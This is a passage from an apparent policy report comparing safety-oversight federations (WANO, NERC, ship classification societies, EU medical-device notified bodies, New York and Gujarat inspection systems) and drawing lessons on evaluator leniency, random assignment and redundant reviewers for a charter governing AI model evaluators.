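When Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in March 2022, both the plant's owner, Energoatom, and Rosenergoatom belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre. At the end of that month, WANO's board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The war was not the only reason for the move, as the heads of both centres had signed an agreement in October 2019 for Paris to take over Energoatom's reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

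The closed Chernobyl plant, a separate member, followed in July. Its management explains in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) that Russian troops had occupied the site and that the Moscow Centre had issued no statement condemning the occupation. Because WANO has several centres, the Ukrainians could leave a regional body they no longer trusted without leaving the federation.

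Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* reports that the agency, a group of governments within the OECD, suspended Russia that spring, but WANO did not suspend its Russian members. WANO's members later resolved in Abu Dhabi to give "focused support" to Zaporizhzhia and to Kursk, a Russian plant near the fighting. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'* quotes their pledge that no member's plant would become isolated from the industry.

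There is a good safety argument for keeping Rosenergoatom in WANO, because an accident at Kursk would be just as dangerous whoever started the war, and expulsion would end WANO's reviews at every Russian plant. But the policy has done little to resolve the position of Zaporizhzhia. European regulators insist that Energoatom is the plant's only legitimate licensee, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. If WANO sent a normal review team to work with the Russian managers, it would be treating the occupier as the operator. Energoatom describes recent work with the Paris Centre at the South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi plants, but not at Zaporizhzhia.

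### The blackout that made NERC's rules binding

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. For decades it resembled WANO. It wrote rules for running the grid, and regional councils of utilities encouraged their members to follow them, but nobody could fine a company that didn't.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. The lines belonged to FirstEnergy, which also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the grid's problems were. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force from the two countries found that several organisations had broken NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory and penalise violations.

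Congress did this in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. It put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of a system that works like this:

1. NERC drafts a standard, such as a rule on keeping trees away from power lines. Voters from the industry and other interested groups must approve it by a two-thirds majority.
2. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself.
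3. NERC signs a delegation agreement with a regional entity, which checks that companies in its area obey the standards. FERC has to approve this agreement too.
4. If a company breaks a standard, the regional entity can propose a fine. NERC reviews the case and files the penalty with FERC, which can change it or set it aside. FERC can also investigate a company itself.

Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million a day for each violation, and the limit has since risen with inflation. FERC chose NERC for the central role in July 2006. The first eight delegation agreements won approval in April 2007, and the standards became mandatory that June (NERC, 2011). Legally, NERC and the regional entities are private bodies backed by a public regulator, as FINRA is in the securities business.

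If a regional body gives up its powers, NERC must find someone else to supervise the companies, so oversight continues, as it does in the Agreement State programme.

### The western grid's police and controllers

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) had two jobs. As the regional entity, it checked whether power companies in the western United States obeyed NERC's standards. As the reliability coordinator, it watched the western grid minute by minute and could order companies to act in an emergency. Separate departments did the two jobs but reported to the same executives. The coordinator also had to obey NERC's standards, so WECC was subject to standards it was responsible for enforcing.

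FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015) describes a blackout that began on the hot afternoon of 8 September 2011, when a major power line in Arizona failed. The electricity it had carried towards San Diego shifted to smaller lines, which overloaded and shut down one after another. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers, or more than five million people, had no power.

WECC had two coordinators on duty in each of its two offices. They called the line's operator, Arizona Public Service, which said it could restore the line within minutes. The coordinators accepted this and issued no orders. But the operator first had to correct a large electrical mismatch between the two ends of the line, and it never discussed this with the coordinators. WECC also knew that a further failure could overload equipment in two neighbouring systems, but did not warn their operators.

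Part of the trouble began earlier, when a WECC committee took the view that, in normal conditions, the western grid had no limits whose violation could start a spreading blackout. WECC's coordinators therefore recognised no such limits anywhere in the west until after the blackout, when they identified several.

FERC and NERC investigated the case together, and WECC agreed to a penalty of $16 million without admitting or denying a violation. It paid $3 million to NERC and the US Treasury, and had to spend the other $13 million on improvements beyond what the standards required. Two months before the blackout, WECC had agreed to pay $350,000 over a 2008 disturbance in Utah, which happened when its predecessor was the coordinator, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2011). FERC took such earlier violations into account when it set the larger penalty.

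After the blackout, WECC asked FERC to let it hand the coordinator's job to a new company, Peak Reliability. The split received final approval in February 2014. WECC continued to police the western grid, including Peak. NERC (2019) published a case in which Peak settled four violations with WECC over an event in October 2017.

WECC's two roles don't fully explain the blackout. The operators misjudged a fast-moving emergency, and they might have made the same mistakes in a separate company. But executives who run a control room have a reason to hope their own inspectors find little wrong with it. The same conflict could arise in AI. Goodfire's two roles at OpenAI, for example, could leave it judging work it had helped with.

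### Why two more regional entities closed

The Southwest Power Pool runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market across much of the central United States. A small unit within it served as the regional entity. FERC started an audit in October 2007, six months after approving the arrangement, and published the result in its *Order Approving Audit Report, Determining Issue of Separation of Functions* (2009). FERC's announcement of the order listed three concerns, including the unit's lack of independence from the market operator and weak oversight by its trustees. FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, pointed out that the Power Pool was itself subject to the standards it had to enforce.

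FERC and NERC first tried to make the arrangement safer. SERC, the regional entity for the south-eastern states, agreed to check the Power Pool's own compliance. In November 2010 FERC began another audit, which again examined the independence of the Power Pool's regional entity (FERC, 2011). In July 2017 the Power Pool decided to stop policing other organisations' compliance. Its regional entity employed 24 of the Power Pool's 605 staff and oversaw 120 companies and other bodies (Southwest Power Pool, 2017).

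NERC's *Joint Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2018) gives two reasons for the Power Pool giving up its policing role: the areas where it ran the grid and where it policed it no longer matched, and it wanted to concentrate on its core work. The petition does not list independence as a reason, although years of scrutiny from FERC are unlikely to have made the role more attractive. NERC divided the 120 bodies between SERC and the Midwest Reliability Organization, and agreed to police the Power Pool itself for the next two years.

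In Florida, independence was clearly the reason the regional entity closed. The Florida Reliability Coordinating Council served its member utilities and was both the regional entity and a reliability coordinator. SERC had checked the council's own compliance since 2010, but NERC eventually decided that this was not enough. It concluded that a regional entity should be a separate company from the organisations it supervises, according to its *Joint Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2019). The council reviewed its structure in response, and in October 2018 its board voted to close the regional entity. SERC took over supervision of all 36 organisations. FERC (2019) approved the change, and nobody filed a protest.

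NERC could enforce its decision in Florida because the council held its powers under a delegation agreement that would expire at the end of 2020. WANO's London office has nothing comparable. If it decided that the companies in a region had too much influence over their own centre, it would have to persuade a main board on which those companies sit.

### Choosing a regional body

Companies may want to move to a more lenient region. Several Nebraska utilities asked to leave the Midwest Reliability Organization for the Southwest Power Pool's regional entity, though they may have had good reasons for wanting to move. NERC, the central office, refused. The Southwest Power Pool Regional Entity (2011), which wanted to supervise the utilities, appealed to FERC in March 2011, and FERC also refused the move in July. FERC (2011) had already said, when it approved NERC's rules on transfers, that a company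 "does not have a right to choose" its regional entity.

FERC wants NERC to treat companies consistently enough that they have no reason to seek out a favourable region. WANO gives its members more choice of region, which helped the Ukrainians. A charter for AI evaluators could combine consistency with choice by letting a developer or member change region if it gives a reason and someone outside both regions approves.

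### NERC's latest assessment

Every five years NERC has to show FERC that it and its regional entities are doing their jobs. NERC writes the assessment itself, and FERC then reviews it. The latest covers 2019 to 2023, and NERC's *2024 Performance Assessment Highlights ERO Enterprise Collaboration, Innovation, and Improved Grid Performance* (2024) describes the grid's performance in those years as "high and improving". RTO Insider reported that after the previous assessment, FERC renewed NERC's certification but told it to audit its regional entities.

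FERC accepted the latest assessment in December 2024 and found that NERC and all six regional entities still met the legal requirements. To judge them more objectively, it also ordered NERC to propose measures of how well NERC writes and enforces standards. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) proposes 11 measures. One tracks how long NERC takes to act after it identifies a risk, and counts anything over a year as delayed. Others track whether regional entities assess a company's risks before they audit it, which should show whether one region is assessing risks less thoroughly than it should.

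FERC had also suggested measuring how long NERC takes to write a standard. NERC replied that projects vary too much for this to be fair, and proposed instead to measure how many ballots pass and how much support a draft gains between votes. These measures would show how far the industry agrees with a standard but not how good it is, since a weak rule may well pass faster than a strict one.

The next assessment is due in 2029. FERC proposed shortening the cycle to three years, but NERC and the regional entities objected that the extra work would distract their staff from more important tasks. FERC withdrew the proposal in July 2024 (FERC, *Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessments; Withdrawal*, 2024).

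### How much the law explains

The two federations differ most in what the centre can do to a regional body that falls short.

| | WANO | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A charter that operators accept | Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, in the United States |
| Independence | Regional companies fill 12 of 15 seats on the main board | Independent trustees run NERC; regional entities must be separate from those they police |
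| Uniformity | Common review criteria; internal assessments of each centre | Mandatory standards; NERC oversees the regional entities and FERC reviews the whole system |
| Choice of region | By location or expertise; members may join several | No right to choose |
| Sanctions | A confidential rating and pressure from other chief executives | Fines, which FERC can review |
| Public record | Very limited | Many penalties, orders and assessments |

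The law gave NERC more control over its regions than WANO has over its centres. NERC helped to punish one regional body for its conduct as a coordinator and decided that another had to change its structure, and FERC supported it both times. WANO has assessed its centres, but there is no public sign that it has ever taken work away from one.

This does not show that NERC prevents more accidents than WANO. A utility has less to fear from a neighbour's blackout than a nuclear operator has from another plant's meltdown, so NERC may need fines more than WANO does. In most countries, national regulators also back up WANO's reviews. Meltdowns are so rare that a decade with several may be mostly bad luck, whereas power cuts happen often enough to compare rates over time.

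The grid's history is a fairer test because it shows how the same industry acted with and without binding rules. After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants protect their equipment from freezing, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021, a longer and colder spell froze many plants and disrupted the gas supply. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died. NERC then wrote binding standards for cold weather, the first of which took effect in 2023.

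The grid has since come through periods of extreme cold without significant disruption, according to a report by FERC, NERC and the regional entities. The report credits both recommendations from earlier storms and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. The binding standards probably helped too, but because storms differ, nobody can say how much.

Legal power also does little if the overseer doesn't use it. Japan's nuclear regulator could have ordered improvements at Fukushima Daiichi, but a parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner had left the plant unprepared. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council's standards had been mandatory for four years when San Diego lost power in 2011.

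WANO's great advantage is that it has American, Chinese and Russian members, and no parliament could have passed a law that covered all of them. Congress could give an AI standards body powers like NERC's over developers that sell in the United States, but not over a Chinese company that stayed out of the American market. To recruit such a company, a federation would probably have to start with terms closer to WANO's, including confidential reviews and a seat for the company on a regional board.

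## Do inspectors who compete for clients become lenient?

Unlike an American power company, which cannot choose the regional body that polices it, a shipowner chooses and pays its own inspector. It can pick from a dozen large inspection bodies, called classification societies, and many smaller ones. These societies are the closest existing thing to a federation of overseers, and they have spent decades trying to stop owners from choosing a lenient inspector.

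A classification society publishes technical rules on ships' hulls, engines and electrical systems. It approves a ship's design, then surveys the ship during construction and regularly while it is in service. IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022) traces the system back 250 years to London insurers who wanted an independent view of a ship before they agreed to cover it. Shipowners now pay for the societies' certificates, though insurers still rely on them.

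The societies also work for governments. Each ship flies the flag of a state, which has to check that the ship meets international safety rules, and many states delegate this work to the societies. A surveyor may therefore be acting both for the owner, who pays for the survey, and for a government that has no inspector of its own on board.

Suppose a surveyor finds corroded steel in a 22-year-old tanker. Replacing it would cost $1 million and keep the ship out of work for three weeks. If the surveyor's society insists on replacement, the owner may move this ship and ten others to a society that would accept a patch.

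### How the association binds its members

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) has existed since 1968, and its members' rules cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. IACS makes forum shopping harder in three ways.

The first is a set of minimum technical requirements, which members put into their own rules and may exceed. The most comprehensive cover the hulls of double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers ordered since April 2006. According to IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, a set of legal commitments from 2009, each member's governing body has to ratify a requirement before adopting it, as in a confederation. But members also have to pass compliance audits, and IACS can suspend or remove those that fail. A member that kept refusing requirements would risk losing its membership, so in practice IACS is closer to a federation.

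Those audits are the second safeguard. IACS leaves them to independent certification bodies, which check each society's management system against a common standard. However, IACS's *Quality Commitment* lets each member choose its own auditor from those that qualify, just as clients choose their society.

The third is an agreement on ships that change society. IACS (2021) calls the old society the "losing society" and the new one the "gaining society". Lloyd's Register, a British member, explains that for ships aged 15 or over, the losing society must itself confirm that the owner has completed every overdue survey and every repair that the society demanded. The gaining society must also inspect the ship, more thoroughly the older it is. A ship of 20 years or more needs a full survey, including time in dock.

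Under this agreement, the owner of the corroded tanker could still leave, but would have to replace the steel first. IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, recommends a similar rule in its *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters*. The recommendation applies to all societies that work for governments, including those outside IACS.

### The Erika and the Prestige

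On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The year before, the ship had switched from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA, both members of IACS. A few weeks before the wreck, a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion in the ballast tanks but let the ship keep sailing until a closer inspection, due by January. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the ship's owner and its manager. It fined RINA €375,000 and made the four jointly liable for €192 million in damages. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

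IACS tightened its transfer rules after the Erika sank, but they could not have prevented the loss of the Prestige, which had been with the American Bureau of Shipping since it was new. The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke up and sank off north-west Spain in November 2002. The bureau had surveyed it in China the year before and again in Dubai that May. Spain sued the bureau in New York for about $1 billion and lost, because the courts found too little evidence that the bureau had been reckless.

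A transfer rule only matters when a client leaves. A society can also be lenient to keep a client, and then it成 makes no demand for repairs that could be passed on to another society. Neither wreck proves that this happened, since a surveyor can also make an honest mistake about a rusty hull.

### European controls and the open door

The European Union had regulated classification societies since 1994, and it tightened its rules after each wreck. Under the earlier law, EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, already assessed the societies every two years by visiting their head offices and some of their regional offices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) put the European Commission in charge of recognising societies. An EU country may delegate its ship inspections only to a recognised society. The regulation also allowed the Commission to fine a society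 up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from this work. The Commission can withdraw recognition if a society's failures become an unacceptable threat to safety.

Port inspectors provide a further check because shipowners cannot choose them. Most European coastal states and Canada coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. If inspectors detain a ship for a fault that its classification society should have caught, the detention counts against the society. The member states publish the results and rate the societies each year. The large IACS members usually get the top rating, and the worst ratings go mostly to small societies outside IACS.

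These ratings probably exaggerate the difference between strict and lenient societies, because owners of well-kept ships tend to choose well-known societies. But since 2011 a society's rating has helped determine how often port inspectors board its clients' ships. An owner who saves money on a survey by choosing a lenient society may therefore lose those savings through more frequent inspections in port.

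In the same year as the new regulation, the Commission also examined IACS as a possible cartel. According to the European Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009), it was concerned that IACS might have kept other societies from joining. Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009) reports that IACS had always maintained that cooperation between its members served safety. Without admitting an infringement, IACS promised to admit any society that met published criteria, such as independence from shipowners and shipbuilders and enough in-house staff. It also agreed to let outsiders join its technical working groups and use its technical requirements for free, and to set up an independent appeals board.

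Competition officials wanted more societies to be able to compete, while safety officials worried about the existing competition. Published criteria partly satisfy both, because they keep out weak inspectors without letting members exclude a good rival. They also support the model charter's rule that members should not vote on applicants.

IACS removed the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Maritime Page, a shipping website, attributes the decision to sanctions rather than the quality of the register's work. The membership criteria from 2009 do not mention sanctions. The removal shows that IACS can remove a large member, but not that it would remove one for lenient surveys. The Russian register still inspects ships, although the EU has since closed its ports to most ships that the register certifies.

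### Breast implants and a fictitious hip

The EU has a similar system for medical devices, under a single law. A manufacturer of a higher-risk device, such as an implant, needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any EU country and pays its fees, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. In the early 2010s there were about 80 notified bodies.

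The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. A German patient argued in her lawsuit that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. French health inspectors discovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

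PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before visits, and its founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that the law of the time did not generally require surprise visits or product tests, although a notified body had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The case is evidence of what an inspector can miss when the client knows the date of every visit, but there is little to suggest that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its business.

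In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested forum shopping. They invented a metal hip implant similar in design to ones that had already harmed patients and, posing as its manufacturer, approached several notified bodies. Some were willing to approve it. The test doesn't show how common such leniency was, because the journalists approached only a few bodies and looked for weak ones. But a real manufacturer could have done the same, and would have needed only one certificate to sell the hip across Europe.

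In 2013 the EU began sending joint teams, with experts from the Commission and other countries, to assess notified bodies alongside the national authority. A national authority could no longer approve a weak body without its neighbours noticing. A 2017 law, which took effect in May 2021, went further:

- Notified bodies have to make surprise visits to each manufacturer at least every five years.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals.
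- A lead auditor should generally not inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The stricter approval process also caused a shortage of notified bodies. Only about 20 had qualified when the law took effect, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for older devices, partly because there were too few inspectors to assess them.

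### Car inspections in New York

Ships and implants provide cases but few good comparisons. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) has far more data, covering 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 private stations in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Most of them also repair cars, which is far more profitable than testing. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

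Bennett and colleagues counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. With an average pass rate of 93 per cent, this means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

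Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, so the study looked for signs of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

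Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Nearby competitors did not raise pass rates at the 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. They also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Stations in their first year were stricter than average if they had no nearby competitors, but each competitor raised their pass rates much more than it did at established stations.

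Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They acknowledge they cannot prove causation, because stations choose where to open. Competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations wrongly passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Even a station with no rival within two blocks has a reason to be lenient, because it seeks repair work and its customers can drive further.

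In 2010 the state audited every station at least once, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations may well have cheated more without these audits, but competition still had an effect.

More competitors do not always lead to more misconduct. In a theoretical model by the economist Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising. A car owner can get the same test at any station, so stations have little room to specialise. Evaluators of AI models have more room, since a developer that needs a test for biological risks can't hire a team that knows only about hacking.

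### Factory audits in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, because it changed how inspectors got their work. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

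Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
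3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the pool paid auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. For fine particles in smoke, the engineers found 59 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while auditors had reported 7 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

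The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the trial.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

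The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished if inspectors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest inspection seems to have changed factories' behaviour only where they expected the regulator to act on the results.

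Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers also explain that the changes probably depend on one another, because without repeat readings an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work, or take a bribe. Repeat readings alone would also not be enough, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.

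Gujarat adopted only part of this package. In 2015 it introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software that leaves officials and auditors no choice in either. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the trial, reports that the state still had not introduced repeat readings at the factories. The trial therefore doesn't show that the system Gujarat uses is as effective as the one it tested.

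### Which charter rules remove the incentive

A charter can make leniency unprofitable or punish it afterwards. The table compares the main rules on this point.

| Rule | Effect on the incentive to be lenient | Tried in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Clients cannot reward a lenient inspector with more work | Gujarat | Needs several qualified inspectors |
| Fixed fees from a central pool | Clients cannot pay for a good report | Gujarat | Clients can offer other favours |
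| Old findings follow the client | Clients gain little by leaving a strict inspector | Shipping | Useless if the first inspector recorded no fault |
| Common minimum standards | Inspectors cannot compete by weakening their rules | Shipping, medical devices | Inspectors can still apply the rules leniently |
| Random rechecks | A false report becomes riskier, and accuracy can pay | Gujarat | Need a result that someone else can reproduce |
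| Fines, suspension and loss of licence | None until someone detects the leniency | New York, shipping | Weak if detection is rare |

Random assignment and pooled fees do the most to remove the incentive to be lenient. Penalties look much weaker on their own, since before the trial auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certificates and still filed false reports. Penalties need rechecks to be credible. Limits on how long an inspector may serve the same client are also weak if the client chooses the replacement, as factories did in Gujarat.

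The model charter already combines a lottery with a pooled fund, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing and disclosure.

Random assignment would be harder to use in AI than in Gujarat, where 18 audit firms shared 233 factories in the first year of the trial. An auditor there who annoyed one factory had plenty of others to work for. An AI evaluator randomly assigned to one of the few leading developers will probably want to work with that developer again soon. Random assignment stops the developer from choosing its evaluator, but the evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

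Pooled fees would also remove less of the incentive to be lenient, because AI developers control access to their models and can offer an evaluator's staff better-paid jobs. The model charter's common access terms deal with developers' control over access, but neither a lottery nor a pooled fund can stop staff from hoping to work for the company they are testing.

An AI system also takes longer to understand than a factory chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may need assignments longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes time, such as financial accounting. An evaluator that had to learn a new developer's systems every few months would miss a lot, while one that stayed for five years might become too friendly with the developer. Europe's three-year limit for lead auditors of medical devices is a reasonable compromise, provided someone other than the developer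 picks the successor.

Rechecks may be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney two weeks later and compare the numbers. But Alder and Birch tested the same AI model and disagreed in good faith because their sessions differed in length. If a charter paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, an evaluator that had found a real danger could lose pay for reporting it. Basing such payments on tests with a known answer, such as a model with a deliberately planted fault, would be safer.

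Having few evaluators may help, because inspectors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, according to Duflo and colleagues. They add that this has not been enough to keep reports reliable without regulation. A developer that dislikes METR's findings has few equally respected evaluators to turn to. If a government licensed many new evaluators to meet demand, the new ones might respond most strongly to competition, as new car inspection stations did in New York.

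The shipping industry's rule on old findings would be the easiest to adopt, because it works even with only two evaluators. If a developer replaced Alder with Birch after a harsh report, Birch could not clear the model until Alder confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. The charter would need to let the developer appeal to an independent panel, since Alder might be wrong or resent losing the work.

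## Do several reviewers catch more than one?

Alder and Birch could both be honest and still miss a danger. Supporters of a federation hope that one group will catch what another has missed, an idea that the American political scientist Martin Landau defended in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Administrative theorists at the time treated overlap between agencies as waste. Landau's article opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the plane to make up for a rudder problem. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

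Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on weapons buying, quotes the core of the argument. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a system built from unreliable parts can be more reliable than any of them. According to Landau, this need not take many spare parts, because reliability grows far faster than their number. Overlap also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces Landau's warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. In the blog's example, the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and learned that this was too much only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

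### Shared blind spots

If n reviewers each miss a danger with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that they all miss it is p^n. For example, if each reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangers, the chance that three reviewers all miss a given danger is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 in 100.

Real mistakes often share a cause. The joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first, but the cold morning stiffened both.

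Nuclear engineers have a simple way to allow for this, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures come from a common cause, and that this cause makes every component in the group fail at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, explains. The remaining failures are independent. For reviewers, the chance that all of them miss a danger is roughly

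βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the chance that a danger falls in the reviewers' shared blind spot, and the second is the chance that they all miss it independently. With p = 0.2, n = 3 and β = 0.3, this gives 0.06 + 0.14³, or about 0.063. Three reviewers are still better than one, but they miss nearly eight times as many dangers as in the first calculation.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 | All miss, if β = 0.3 |
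|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

When β is 0.3, the miss rate cannot fall below 0.06, however many reviewers there are. Two reviewers with β at 0.1 have a lower miss rate than a hundred with β at 0.3. A federation that already has three members testing a model would therefore gain more from making those members less alike than from adding a fourth.

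The model is crude, because in practice two reviewers out of three might share a blind spot, but it is widely used. The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests it for calculating how often safety equipment will fail when needed. Engineers usually put β for such equipment between 1 and 10 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured β for AI evaluators, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

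### Who can block a release

Reviewers can also raise a false alarm about a safe model. Suppose each does this 10 per cent of the time, and that all their mistakes are independent. The results then depend heavily on how many reviewers must object to stop a release.

| Rule | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three can block | 0.008 | 0.271 |
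| Two of three must agree to block | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All three must agree to block | 0.488 | 0.001 |

If three reviewers must all agree before they can block a proposal, they miss more dangers than one reviewer working alone. Two reviewers with a veto each miss a danger with probability 0.04, compared with 0.058 for five reviewers who decide by majority. A charter's voting rule therefore matters at least as much as the number of reviewers.

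Which rule is best depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If five out of 100 models were dangerous, a veto would catch about half a dangerous model more on average than majority voting, and would wrongly block 23 more safe ones. That is 48 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught, which may be acceptable if the danger is a pandemic but not if it is a rude chatbot.

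A veto is most valuable when the reviewers are really different, because it looks worse when their misses have a common cause. If β is 0.3 for misses, the veto's miss rate rises from 0.008 to 0.063, while the majority's rises only from 0.104 to 0.113. The number of false alarms for each extra danger caught rises to about 91.

The model charter uses neither rule. In the dispute between Alder and Birch, one warning triggered the developer's promise to hold the model back until a retest. Suppose two members test every model and a third retests it whenever either raises an alarm. If the retest is no more accurate than the first tests, a dangerous model gets through 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than with a single reviewer, because the retest can cancel a correct warning. If the retest is wrong only 5 per cent of the time in either direction, the miss rate falls to about 9 per cent and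 the false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent, both lower than under majority voting. However, 19 per cent of safe models are held back for an unnecessary retest.

### What NASA's reviewers could stop

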